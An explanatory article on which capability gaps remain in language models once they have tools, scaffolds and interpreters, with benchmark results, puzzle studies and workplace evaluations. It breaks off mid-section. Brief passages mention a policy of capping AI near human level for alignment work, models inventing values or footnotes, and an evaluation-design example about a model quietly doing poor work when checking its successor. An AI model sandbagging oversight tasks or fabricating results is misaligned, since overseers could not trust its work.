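# Capability gaps that tool access leaves in language models

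## Fixed models, tools and the idea of a human-level plateau

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment should come next. It learns to do this from an enormous quantity of writing, and most of today's chatbots and coding assistants are built on one. By itself, the model can only write, so it cannot look up this morning's exchange rate or run the code it has written. Developers therefore connect models to outside programs such as search engines, code interpreters and proof checkers (which verify each step of a mathematical proof). This is called tool access. Tools fix only some of a model's weaknesses. If a model with good tools still falls short of skilled people at a task, the shortfall is a residual gap. Such gaps matter for judging how much open-ended work, especially scientific research, AI can take over. They also matter for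 a policy proposal to hold AI near human level for some years while researchers work out how to make it safe.

### Weights, tool calls and scaffolds

A model's knowledge and skill are stored in its weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines as numbers representing the strength of the connections between nodes in a neural network. Large models have billions of weights. During training, software adjusts them repeatedly to improve the model's predictions. They are called "fixed" because they stop changing when training ends. When someone types a question, the computer converts the text into numbers, uses the weights to calculate a probability for each possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. None of this changes the weights. What a model picks up during a conversation lasts only as long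 as the words remain in its context, the stretch of text it can read at one time.

A tool call fits into the same process. OpenAI's programming guide *Function calling* uses the example of a question about the weather in Paris. The application sends the model the user's question and a list of tools, including one that fetches the weather for a given location. The model writes a request containing the tool's name and the word "Paris". Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model "never runs anything on its own", so the application runs the query and gets back 25 degrees. It then sends the model everything so far, including the result, which is usually plain text. The model either writes the final answer or makes another request, and the cycle can repeat as often as the task requires.

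A tool changes a model's context but not its weights. The model still has to recognize that a tool would help, pick the right one, fill in the request and interpret the result. A calculator is no help if the model enters the wrong sum. Part of this skill comes from training. Anthropic optimized its Claude models on thousands of successful runs with its own formats for common tools, and reports that Claude uses those more reliably than custom tools that do the same job. Two models given the same search engine may therefore benefit from it to quite different degrees.

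The software that runs this cycle is called the scaffold. A simple scaffold passes requests and results back and forth. A more elaborate one might make the model write a plan first, store its notes, or have a second copy of the model review the first copy's work. Elicitation is the broader term for getting more out of a model without changing its weights. It includes better prompts, tools and scaffolds, as well as more computation, such as letting the model write at greater length before answering or try a problem many times. A model's effective capability is what it can do with these methods applied.

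Scaffolds can make a large difference to a model's accuracy. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models under three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that require browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 points for GPT-5.5. The 28-point figure needs some care, because it excludes runs spoiled by a software fault (counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points) and because the simplest scaffold had a different set of tools from the other two. Even a 14-point gap would be enough to change the order of models on many leaderboards. Starace had also predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results contradicted this.

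### The plateau proposal

If effective capability can rise while the weights stay fixed, it is harder to stop AI at a chosen level. The most detailed recent proposal for doing so is Plan A, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a research group, published in July 2026 as *AI 2040*. They offer it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under a verified deal between the United States and China, AI would advance at a restrained pace and then pause in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of top human experts, though it would be cheaper and faster. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would arrive around 2040. The pause is meant to allow time for work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Kokotajlo explained in a July 2026 interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*,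 that vast numbers of expert-level AIs would do much of that research themselves, and that the pause could continue indefinitely if they failed. His colleague Larsen told Axios, for its *First look* (2026), that the aim was to spread the transition over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an earlier halt, before any system can automate AI research. In either case, a limit on training new models does not by itself stop people from attaching better tools and scaffolds to the models they already have. One reader raised a version of this worry in the Alignment Forum's discussion of *AI 2040*, suggesting that newly discovered techniques might lift existing open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to dangerous levels.

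### Measuring what tools leave

How much room tools leave below the human level is something one can measure, at least in principle. Take a set of tasks and record three scores: B for the model without tools, T for the same model with tools, and H for a skilled human. The share of the gap that tools close is then

g = (T − B) / (H − B)

Suppose a model solves 40 percent of the tasks alone and 70 percent with tools, while the human solves 80 percent. Then g = (70 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.75, so tools have closed three quarters of the gap, leaving 10 percentage points. At g = 1 the model with tools matches the human, and above 1 it does better.

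The share can mislead when it is reported without the residual. A model that goes from 0 to 75 where the human scores 100 also has a g of 0.75, but its residual is 25 points. When B is close to H, the denominator is so small that a point or two of noise can change the share greatly, and when B equals H the share is undefined. On a test of only 100 tasks, with independent samples for human and model, the 10-point residual in the example would be about 1.6 standard errors, which is weak evidence that any gap remains.

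The share can also be negative. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, added distracting, irrelevant sentences to school-level arithmetic problems and gave three models a calculator. GPT-4.1-mini solved 90.7 percent of the problems by reasoning in plain text and 76.6 percent with the calculator. To locate the loss, they changed one thing at a time. Making the model write in the format of tool calls, with no tool to call, lowered its score by 4 points. Letting it call a dummy tool that returned nothing useful lowered it by another 38, and replacing the dummy with the real calculator raised it by 28. The 38-point drop probably overstates the effect of the calling procedure, since useless output can itself throw a model off, but that doesn't change the net loss of 14 points. The models were small or older and could solve most of the problems unaided, so the result is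 more a reason for caution about the measure than evidence about current systems.

Somewhat stronger models can also become less accurate with tools. In a preliminary experiment reported in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), web search raised the median error of Claude Sonnet's numerical estimates by 140 percent and that of Gemini Pro's by 77 percent. GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four models at the low reasoning setting used, seemed to improve, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

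A fair test must use the same weights with and without tools, or it mixes the effect of tools with the effect of a better model. *PRIOR* (2026), an experiment with models that could zoom into images and run code, meets this condition. The researchers gave each trained model the same 6,431 questions with and without tools, and subtracted one accuracy from the other. They kept the questions that a model answered directly even though tools were available, which is right if the aim is to measure the effect of access. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) has a tighter design for a narrower purpose. The model gets the same question with no tool, with a tool it does not need, and with that tool after using it earlier in the conversation, so any change in the answer comes from the tool's presence or its earlier use.

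Comparisons of models with and without tools also have to match computation. A model that makes eight tool calls usually generates far more text than one that answers at once, and some of its gain may come from the extra text. The model without tools should get the same amount of computation for reasoning or repeated attempts.

It is less obvious how good the tools should be for a fair test. Poor tools make a gap look more persistent than it is, while very good ones may contain the expertise being tested. *Tool Use and "AI Scientists"*, by the chemistry software developer cwagen, lists the decisions involved in simulating how a drug molecule sits in a protein: how to prepare the structure, which model of the forces to use, how long to let the system settle, and how many repeats to run. A purpose-built tool makes many of these decisions in advance, which is an excellent reason to use one.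 But a high T then reflects the judgment of the tool's builders as well as the model's ability, so a report of the result should describe what the tool already does.

A fair comparison also gives the human the same tools as the model. Suppose the expert in the earlier example scores 80 with a computer and 60 without one. The model's score of 70 gives g = 1.5 and looks superhuman when the expert has no computer, but it is below the expert's score with one.

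All of this is easiest on a checkable task, meaning one whose result people can test quickly, cheaply and reliably, for instance by running code or a proof checker. Without such a check, T and H depend on the opinions of graders, who disagree with one another.

### Three claims that sound alike

"AI cannot do this, even with tools" may mean that tools did not close a gap in a particular test, that nothing tried so far, including better models, has closed it, or that nothing can. These claims need quite different evidence.

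One careful experiment is enough to show whether a tool closes the gap on a particular test, though the result holds only for the models, tools and date in question. In *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026), researchers altered facts in patients' records and scored how well six models responded to the change. Five of the six improved, by between 2.5 and 20.3 percentage points, when they could look up sections of the record. The sixth, GPT-5.4, retrieved the same information as the others but stayed at 5 percent, so its low score was evidently not due to a lack of access to the facts. The best model with the tool reached only 27 percent. Whether that is a residual gap in the strict sense depends on how doctors would score on the same cases, and the study compared only models.

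A claim that nothing has closed a gap requires evidence from the best current models under good elicitation, and the research literature is a poor guide to how those models perform. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. The typical paper tested a model that trailed the best one publicly available at the time by about 1.3 times the difference in capability between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The lag was about a third of that size in the 746 papers that stated when they ran their tests and used a model with a known capability score, so estimated dates may account for some of the larger figure. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, while only a fifth of the full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on. The audit does not show that newer models would have passed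 where older ones failed, only that one can seldom tell from a published failure.

A gap can also disappear from reported results because the original test was faulty. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on the failures of AI agents, therefore urges readers to separate real gains in capability from corrections of earlier measurement error.

Failed tests alone cannot show that a gap is impossible to close. That would take a reason based on how the models work or on the task itself (no tool can supply a fact that nobody has recorded). Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that each barrier people had named for deep learning, the technique behind these models, had been overcome within a couple of years. He gave no tally, and past failed predictions don't prove the next one wrong, but they are a reason to ask anyone who predicts a lasting barrier what would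 cause it.

### Five places to look

People tend to suspect that AI lacks the same few abilities. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, named continual learning, planning, self-awareness and originality as lagging. Five suspected gaps are easiest to see as stages of one project. For example, a manufacturer might ask a model to find out why its new battery loses capacity too fast, and to fix the problem.

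The model must first formulate the problem by turning the complaint "too fast" into a question that an experiment could answer. It must then choose an approach, which takes research judgment (many researchers call it "research taste"), because perhaps two of twenty plausible explanations deserve a month in the laboratory. Carrying out the plan may take hundreds of steps over several weeks, during which the model has to remember the aim and what it has already ruled out. Along the way it will probably make a mistake that no program flags, such as mixing up two batches of cells, and it will have to notice this unprompted. If every known remedy fails, it will need a new idea.

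## What tools repair and what they cannot supply

Tools help most when a model's weakness is in carrying out a well-defined operation. Arithmetic is the simplest example. Without tools, a model predicts the digits of a long product a few at a time, and one wrong digit makes the answer wrong. With a code interpreter, it can write the multiplication as a line of Python and read back the exact product. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) traces the use of code interpreters to two papers from 2023.

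Tools also help with long mechanical procedures. To find every clash in a list of ten thousand room bookings, a model writes the rule for a clash once, and the computer applies it to every pair and returns the clashes. Without the computer, the model would have to compare about fifty million pairs correctly itself.

Other tasks require a model to track state, which means keeping an exact record of something that changes, such as the stock in a warehouse. With tools, the model can write the current state to a file or a program variable and read it back later. How much this helps depends on what the model writes down. When Anthropic let its models keep notes in files while playing Slay the Spire, a deck-building computer game, the files improved the performance of Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) three times as much as that of Opus 4.8.

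A model can fill in missing or outdated facts by querying a search engine and reading the passages it returns. But models are poor at recognizing what they don't know, so they may not search when they need to. In a test of factual recall by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 attempted an answer to 72.6 percent of the questions that it did not get right, up from 63.6 percent for Fable 5.

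### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known argument about how much tools can repair dates from the summer of 2025. Newer models have since replaced all the ones involved, but the argument shows unusually clearly what a code interpreter does and does not fix.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out lengthy working before they answer, on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 and ten need 1,023. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps two groups of checkers along a line. In River Crossing, the player ferries pairs of people over a river in a small boat, with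 rules about who may be together, and in Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had no tools and had to write out every move.

On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better than ordinary versions of the same models. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time, but the models began to fail at around eight disks. As the puzzles neared the size at which the models failed, the models also wrote less working, although they had plenty of room left. They failed at about the same size even when the prompt included the solution algorithm and they only had to follow it. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches might be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

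Some of the failures came from flaws in the test. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that the test included puzzles with no solution and confused a limit on output with a limit on reasoning. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, calculated that a move takes about eight tokens (the text fragments that a model writes), so the 8,191 moves for 13 disks cannot fit into the 64,000 tokens that the models had. The output limit can explain failures at 13 disks but not at eight, where the 255 moves take only about 2,000 tokens.

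Accumulated error better explains those failures. If a model gets each move right with probability p, it completes m moves without a mistake with probability pᵐ. At 99 percent per move, it would complete 255 moves only about 8 percent of the time. A program doesn't make such slips, so giving the model an interpreter should remove this kind of failure.

In *Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (July 2025), Song, Yue and Zhang tried this with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with their ordinary versions, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3. Each model had five attempts at each puzzle.

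| Puzzle | Solved without tools | Solved with Python |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, 13 disks | 0 of 5 for all four models | 5 of 5 for all four |
| Blocks World, 13 blocks | 0 of 5 for all four | 5 of 5 for both reasoning models; 1 of 5 for DeepSeek-V3, 2 of 5 for Qwen 3 |
| River Crossing, 5 pairs | 0 of 5 for all four | 4 of 5 for DeepSeek-R1; 0 of 5 for the others |
| Checker Jumping, 3 checkers a side | 0 of 5 for all four | 0 of 5 for all four |

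In another condition, the models wrote a program for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle but then had to work through it line by line themselves instead of running it. At nine disks, every attempt failed, whereas every attempt with the interpreter succeeded. This comes close to isolating the cause, since the models could evidently produce the algorithm but could not carry it out reliably.

Elsewhere in the table, Python did not help three models on River Crossing. Checker Jumping with three checkers a side takes only 15 moves, which a simple search program finds at once, so models that failed it with Python either wrote faulty programs or gave answers that did not match the grader's requirements, and an interpreter fixes neither problem. Song and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-R1 solved River Crossing for seven to 13 pairs. This is hard to accept because no valid crossing exists for more than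 five pairs with a three-person boat, and they say they kept Apple's boat sizes.

Khan and colleagues at Pfizer used a boat for four, which removes that difficulty. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed with five pairs and a boat for three, and in some attempts it declared solvable puzzles impossible. With Python, it solved the puzzle for 20 pairs. Their evidence is a handful of chat transcripts, which show that the model could solve a puzzle of that size but not how often.

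### How far a model gets without a tool

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, measured how many steps a model can manage without help before its accuracy falls to 50 percent, a number they call the model's horizon. In their main test, models had to find a sequence of swaps between neighbors that would put a row of up to 16 items into a given order. Across twelve models, the horizon ranged from 19 steps for the small Qwen-2.5-7B to 31 for o3-mini. On puzzles that needed more than 20 steps, the models got 17 to 42 percent right by reasoning in text and 76 to 94 percent right with a program that searched exhaustively for the answer.

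Their explanation adds something to the simple pᵐ calculation, because it allows the error rate to grow. For GPT-4o, they estimate the chance of a mistake at step d as

ε(d) = 0.02 + 0.001d

so the chance of getting through m steps without a mistake is at most about

exp(−0.02m − 0.0005m²)

Reliability falls to 50 percent at 22 steps. If the error rate had stayed at 2 percent, it would have fallen that far at about 35 steps. Reliability stays at or above 95 percent for little more than two steps.

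The search program did better than the models at every depth tested, so the data show no point at which tools overtake unaided reasoning, although the paper's title refers to when delegation to tools "becomes necessary". The horizon is instead a guide to when unaided reasoning becomes too unreliable to use. For puzzles of up to ten steps, where the models were right more than 85 percent of the time, setting up a tool may not be worth the effort.

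Guo and colleagues suspect a limit in the architecture. A model uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier text, and they argue that attention spreads more thinly as the text grows. Prompting models to reason at greater length raised accuracy by about one point, and training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 worked solutions raised it by 0.9 points. That training run involved only one small model, so it can't establish a ceiling for large ones. They estimate that the spreading they measured accounts for only about a tenth of the growth in errors.

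The number of steps in the horizon also varies by task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves in a row in Tower of Hanoi, perhaps because the puzzle's moves follow a regular pattern. The newest model in the study was Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, and the reasoning models ran at medium effort, so current models may well have longer horizons.

### What tools add to a model from 2026

On puzzles like these, a tool can do almost all the work. A broad exam gives a better idea of what tools add elsewhere. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge in many subjects. In Anthropic's system card of June 2026, as tabulated by R&D World (2026), Claude Mythos 5 scored 59.0 percent without tools and 64.5 percent with them. The tools added 5.5 percentage points. No one person is expert in everything the exam covers, so a perfect score can stand in for the human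 score H in the formula for the share of the gap closed:

g = (64.5 − 59.0) / (100 − 59.0) ≈ 0.13

The tools were substantial. For the earlier Mythos Preview, *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online digest of Anthropic's documentation, lists web search, page retrieval and code execution, with up to three million tokens of work. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam and had another model check the transcripts for leaked answers. Mythos Preview scored 56.8 percent without tools and 64.7 percent with them. From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, the score without tools rose by about two points, while the score with tools hardly changed. Mythos 5 without tools scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 with them (57.9 percent), so on this exam better weights helped at least as much as a full set of tools.

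Tools closed far more of the gap on GDP.pdf, a test of 100 real-world requests about documents. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi reports that Fable 5 scored 72.7 percent in an internal scaffold and 87.6 percent with Python, which closes 55 percent of the distance to a perfect score. Questions about documents often require extracting figures and calculating with them, which a program does well.

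The scaffold can matter more than individual tools. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the organizers' scaffold and 99.9 percent in OpenAI's. As with a purpose-built tool, some of the credit for the extra 37 points may belong to the scaffold's builders.

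### Executing an operation and deciding on it

A tool executes a request, but the model has to write the request, judge whether it serves the goal, and interpret the result. In the battery project, a model might ask a code interpreter for the average capacity loss in each production batch. The interpreter will calculate the averages correctly, but they are of little use if the problem is a few very bad cells in every batch, and the output won't reveal that.

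Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o and o4-mini the same Python interpreter and the same 20-pair River Crossing puzzle. Both models had solved smaller puzzles by exhaustive search, and both started the large one with a faulty strategy. GPT-4o ran its strategy and presented the result, which broke the rules. o4-mini used the interpreter to simulate its plan, found that it failed, and switched to a method that worked. The interpreter correctly executed both models' requests, but GPT-4o had not used it to check its plan.

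Some tools do seem to make decisions. The search program in *The Deterministic Horizon* is a simple planner that chose every move. The models that used it still failed on 6 to 24 percent of the puzzles because they misformatted the request or miscopied the answer. Better models made fewer of these errors, so they are probably not a lasting obstacle. But the planner could choose the moves only because each puzzle came with a starting position, a list of legal moves and an exact target. The problem of a battery that "loses capacity too fast" comes with none of these, so someone has to supply them before a planner can start.

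A proof checker goes further, since it tests the model's work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it in a language that such a checker can read. If the checker rejects a proof, the model can try again as often as necessary. But the checker verifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement it received. If the author has defined a term slightly wrongly, the checker will certify a theorem about the wrong objects. This risk is small for Fermat's Last Theorem, a one-line statement that mathematicians have studied for centuries, and greater for a theory whose definitions are new.

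A second language model is an exception because it can make decisions, such as questioning the goal, suggesting another approach or rejecting the first model's conclusion. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5 is better at delegating work to other models without instructions to do so. Working as a team can improve results. In R&D World's table, Mythos 5 scores 88.0 percent alone and 93.3 percent as a team of agents on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web.

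When a model calls a copy of itself as a tool, the copy adds computation and a fresh context, which help with slips and missed leads, but its judgment comes from the same weights. A stronger model may supply judgment that the first one lacks, but that gain comes from the better model, not from tool access. The claim that tools leave decisions to the model that calls them therefore holds for programs that follow fixed rules, but not for everything a model can call.

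### What tools cost

Tools also take time and introduce new failures. Models may invent values after a tool fails, and agents may get confused when they have too many tools. *When Do Tools and Planning Help LLMs Think?* (Ghoshal and Al-Bustami, 2026) compared direct answers with an agent that planned, used tools and revised its plan. On questions about events, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 47.5 to 67.5 percent when it worked as the agent, but the average time per question rose from about 8 seconds to 317. On the other task, writing persuasive replies to posts on a Reddit debating forum, planning and search brought no consistent gain, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini did best by answering directly, in about six seconds. The study used 60 examples per task and two old models, so the exact figures matter less than the contrast between the tasks. The agent could look up the facts for the event questions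 in a database, but search results alone do not make an argument persuasive.

A model may also stop reasoning once it has a tool. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, call this tool-induced myopia. They assembled PyMath, a set of 1,679 competition problems that Python helps with but cannot solve alone, and tested seven models on 1,000 of them. For example, a model with a Python interpreter might look for the smallest value of an expression by testing many numbers, whereas the same model without one would derive it. The value found by testing may well be right, but testing many numbers does not prove that no smaller value exists.

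With the interpreter, average accuracy rose from 37.8 to 43.3 percent, and o4-mini gained the most, at 19.3 points. GPT-5 then compared the reasoning in solutions that had reached the correct answer. For GPT-4.1-mini, it rated the version without tools better in 58.6 percent of comparisons and the version with tools better in 41.4 percent. The paper's headline claim that models without tools win "up to 41.5% more often" comes from this result. With the interpreter, arithmetic errors became rarer, while errors of logic and unjustified assumptions became more common.

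The two headline figures come from different models, and together they overstate the trade-off. GPT-4.1-mini, which also did worse with a calculator in Zhang and colleagues' arithmetic test, gained no accuracy from the interpreter. The judge rated o4-mini's reasoning slightly better with the tool, and Claude Opus 4's clearly better. On average, it preferred the solutions without tools by only 52.4 to 47.6 percent. However, all seven models left out more of the reference solution's steps when they had the interpreter, although a model can also skip those steps because it has found a different valid route.

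Part of the problem seems to be habit. When the researchers added one sentence telling GPT-4.1 to treat code results only as hints, the judge preferred the new solutions to the original tool-assisted ones in 52.7 percent of comparisons, but accuracy fell from 27.0 to 25.1 percent. Training the model on pairs of better and worse solutions worked better, with the judge preferring its reasoning in 58.2 percent of comparisons and accuracy rising slightly to 27.6 percent.

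## Turning a loose aim into a workable problem

Before a planner or any other program can start on open-ended work, someone has to find out what the client wants, choose a question, decide what would count as an answer, and turn the question into a task that a person or program can carry out.

### From a complaint to an experiment

Suppose the battery manufacturer promises that its cells will keep 80 percent of their capacity for 1,000 charging cycles. A model with a search engine can look up what competitors promise and how fast cells of this type usually fade. With a code interpreter, it can find from the company's test logs that the typical cell lasts 900 cycles, while one in fifty lasts only 300. This work is useful and would take a person days.

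But the company's aim is still unclear to the model. Cutting the warranty bill probably means finding out what is wrong with the one cell in fifty, while winning back reviewers who dislike how the product ages means finding out why ordinary cells fall 100 cycles short. The test logs fit both questions equally well. A search of the company's email might reveal the aim if somebody wrote it down, but otherwise the model has to ask.

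The next step is to say what would count as an answer. "Find the cause" is too vague to test. A usable target might be a change in manufacturing after which no more than one battery cell in a thousand falls below 80 percent of its original capacity within 1,000 cycles. A program can estimate the warranty bill at failure rates of one in a thousand and one in five hundred, but it can't decide how much the company should pay to achieve the lower rate.

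Finally, the laboratory has to turn the target into an experiment. At four cycles a day, a 1,000-cycle test takes 250 days. The laboratory could speed it up by running the cells hot, but heat may cause a kind of damage that never occurs in customers' batteries. Search helps again here because other laboratories have published comparisons of hot and normal aging. Someone must then judge whether those results apply to this cell.

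### Tests on real office work

Most benchmarks don't test these steps because their designers have already done them. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), by Anson Ho, attributes this to grading, since benchmarks have to be quick and cheap to run, which restricts them to tidy tasks with definite answers. Ho's example is GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of job tasks that hundreds of experts helped build. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it soon after its release, yet the economic effects of AI remained modest.

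Epoch AI is a research group that tracks progress in AI. In February 2026, Ho took three tasks from work at Epoch, spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI agents to do each one, and estimated when an agent would have an even chance of succeeding on the first try.

| Task | What Ho supplied | Result | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website of an economic model with over 40 parameters | The paper, the original site, descriptions of the graphs, parameter ranges | Claude Code built a working site, but many of its predictions were far off and some features were missing | Late 2027 |
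| Write a newsletter article about a survey of AI forecasts | The subject, the data, earlier articles, two rounds of comments | Claude Opus 4.5's article had so many small errors that Ho preferred to start again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | The article | ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text to one site but made up the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

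Ho had mostly defined the problem himself. He points out that Claude did not even have to think of the article's subject. Still, some of the problems arose because Claude did not know what he wanted. Its first draft had no graphs, left out some of the survey's questions and put the description of the respondents near the end. Ho wrote about forty comments over the two rounds, and the revisions fixed some problems but introduced new ones. He thought that weak data analysis and too little knowledge of his preferences held Claude back more than its prose did.

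Ho finds writing an article easier than building the website, but he expects AI to master article writing later. People can't easily say what makes an article good, he argues, so companies struggle to measure improvement or train for it. These are one person's forecasts, based on three tasks he chose partly because they would be hard for AI, and he didn't try very hard to get the best out of the agents.

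Epoch has since turned the idea into a regular evaluation, the Epoch Automation Reports. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarized the reports in October. The evaluation uses five kinds of tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The models have tools and must gather much of the context themselves. Graders check the output against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet, and the score is the percentage met. Epoch would be content to hand a task over to a model that scored 100 percent on it.

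Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October, each averaging 65 percent. Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean AI is 65 percent of the way to automating the work, since the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. Epoch would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. None met the employee standard, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

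A model can meet most of the requirements and still pass no task. Suppose each task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently with probability q. It then passes a task with probability q¹⁰, which is about 1 percent for q = 0.65, 11 percent for q = 0.8, and 60 percent for q = 0.95. On ten such tasks, a model with q = 0.8 would have roughly a one-in-three chance of passing none. These figures are only illustrative, because real requirements vary in difficulty and a model that misses one may well miss others. Still, passes could become common rather suddenly as q rises.

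Epoch's way of choosing tasks also lowers the number of passes. The researchers removed a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If tasks leave the set once models can do them, the finding that no model passed anything applies only to the remaining tasks and is little evidence of how well models can do the whole job.

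### Better weights or better tools?

In October, even with tools, the best model fell 35 points short of what Epoch expects of an employee. Better weights have probably narrowed this residual gap in places. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote Ho's article in February, it could already produce graphs but sometimes misplaced text in them, even after feedback. By October, Fable 5.1 usually got a basic chart right at the first attempt. This improvement more likely came from the newer model's training than from a new tool, though the two tasks were different.

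A change in the average from one round to the next would be harder to interpret. Suppose a company's newest model scored 15 points more than its predecessor with the same tasks, grading and tools. The newer weights would be the most likely cause, but the company might also have improved its scaffold, and an average over a small set of tasks is not very precise. With ten tasks and a standard deviation of 30 points in the gap between the models across tasks, the average gap would have a standard error of about 9.5 points, so a gain of 15 could be due to chance.

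A higher average would not show that models had become better at formulating problems, because the gains could all come from coding and data analysis. Epoch would also have to score the same models without tools to calculate what share of the gap tools close.

### From promising directions to actionable experiments

The October result most relevant to formulation comes from Hong and colleagues, who found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could carry out.

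A good research direction can leave nearly everything undecided. "Find out whether models become overconfident on longer tasks" is relevant and plausible, and published papers contain many similar suggestions that a model can learn from. To turn this suggestion into an experiment, the researcher has to choose the models and tasks, define overconfidence, decide how to measure length, set a budget, and say what result would count against the idea. One bad choice can ruin the experiment, as happened when GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot for Epoch and gave the models under test too few tokens to finish their answers.

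Sample size shows how closely the part a tool can do is tied to the part it can't. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether longer tasks lower a model's accuracy from 70 percent, using separate sets of short and long tasks. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop of d, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, each set needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

tasks, where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. For a drop of 10 points, to 60 percent, n is about 350. For a drop of 5 points it is about 1,370. An interpreter does this sum instantly. Whether a 5-point drop matters enough to justify four times the cost depends on why anyone wants to know, and a model that picks 5 or 10 without thinking about that will get a precise answer to a question nobody had.

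Hong and colleagues saw the same contrast across their tasks. Models did better when the job was clearly defined and worse when they had to use judgment or pick up a pattern from examples. In one task, Fable 5.1 was given many samples of Epoch's graphics, which showed the house style but included no rule about what to leave out. It still produced a chart cluttered with far too much information, while Epoch's designer drew a simple one.

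### Designing a test for AI

Designing an AI evaluation is a good test of this skill because the designer has to turn a worry into a specific problem. The worry might be that a model would quietly do poor work when asked to check its own successor. The designer has to decide what behavior would be evidence of that, build a situation in which an honest model and a dishonest one would act differently, and make sure that an honest but clumsy model doesn't get the same score as a dishonest one. Search can turn up earlier evaluations to borrow from, and running a draft on a few models can show that it fails to distinguish them because they all score zero. But even a draft that does distinguish them may be measuring something other than the behavior that worried the designer.

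METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used this as a task in its latest review of capabilities relevant to AI research, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20. Models designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's employees judged none of the designs useful. It also says that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These statements could both be true if the bar is an acceptable proposal rather than one METR would adopt. On that reading, models improved a good deal within a year but had still not produced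 a design that the staff wanted to use.

A verdict like this depends on the taste of a few expert readers, who might disagree with each other about a colleague's proposal. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-check tasks will remain difficult to establish.

### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

Evaluations show how models handle planning tasks, and records from inside an AI company show how often people give them such tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents into six phases of AI research, following a scheme from Epoch: deciding what to work on, designing studies and systems, building code and datasets, running experiments, analyzing results, and communicating them.

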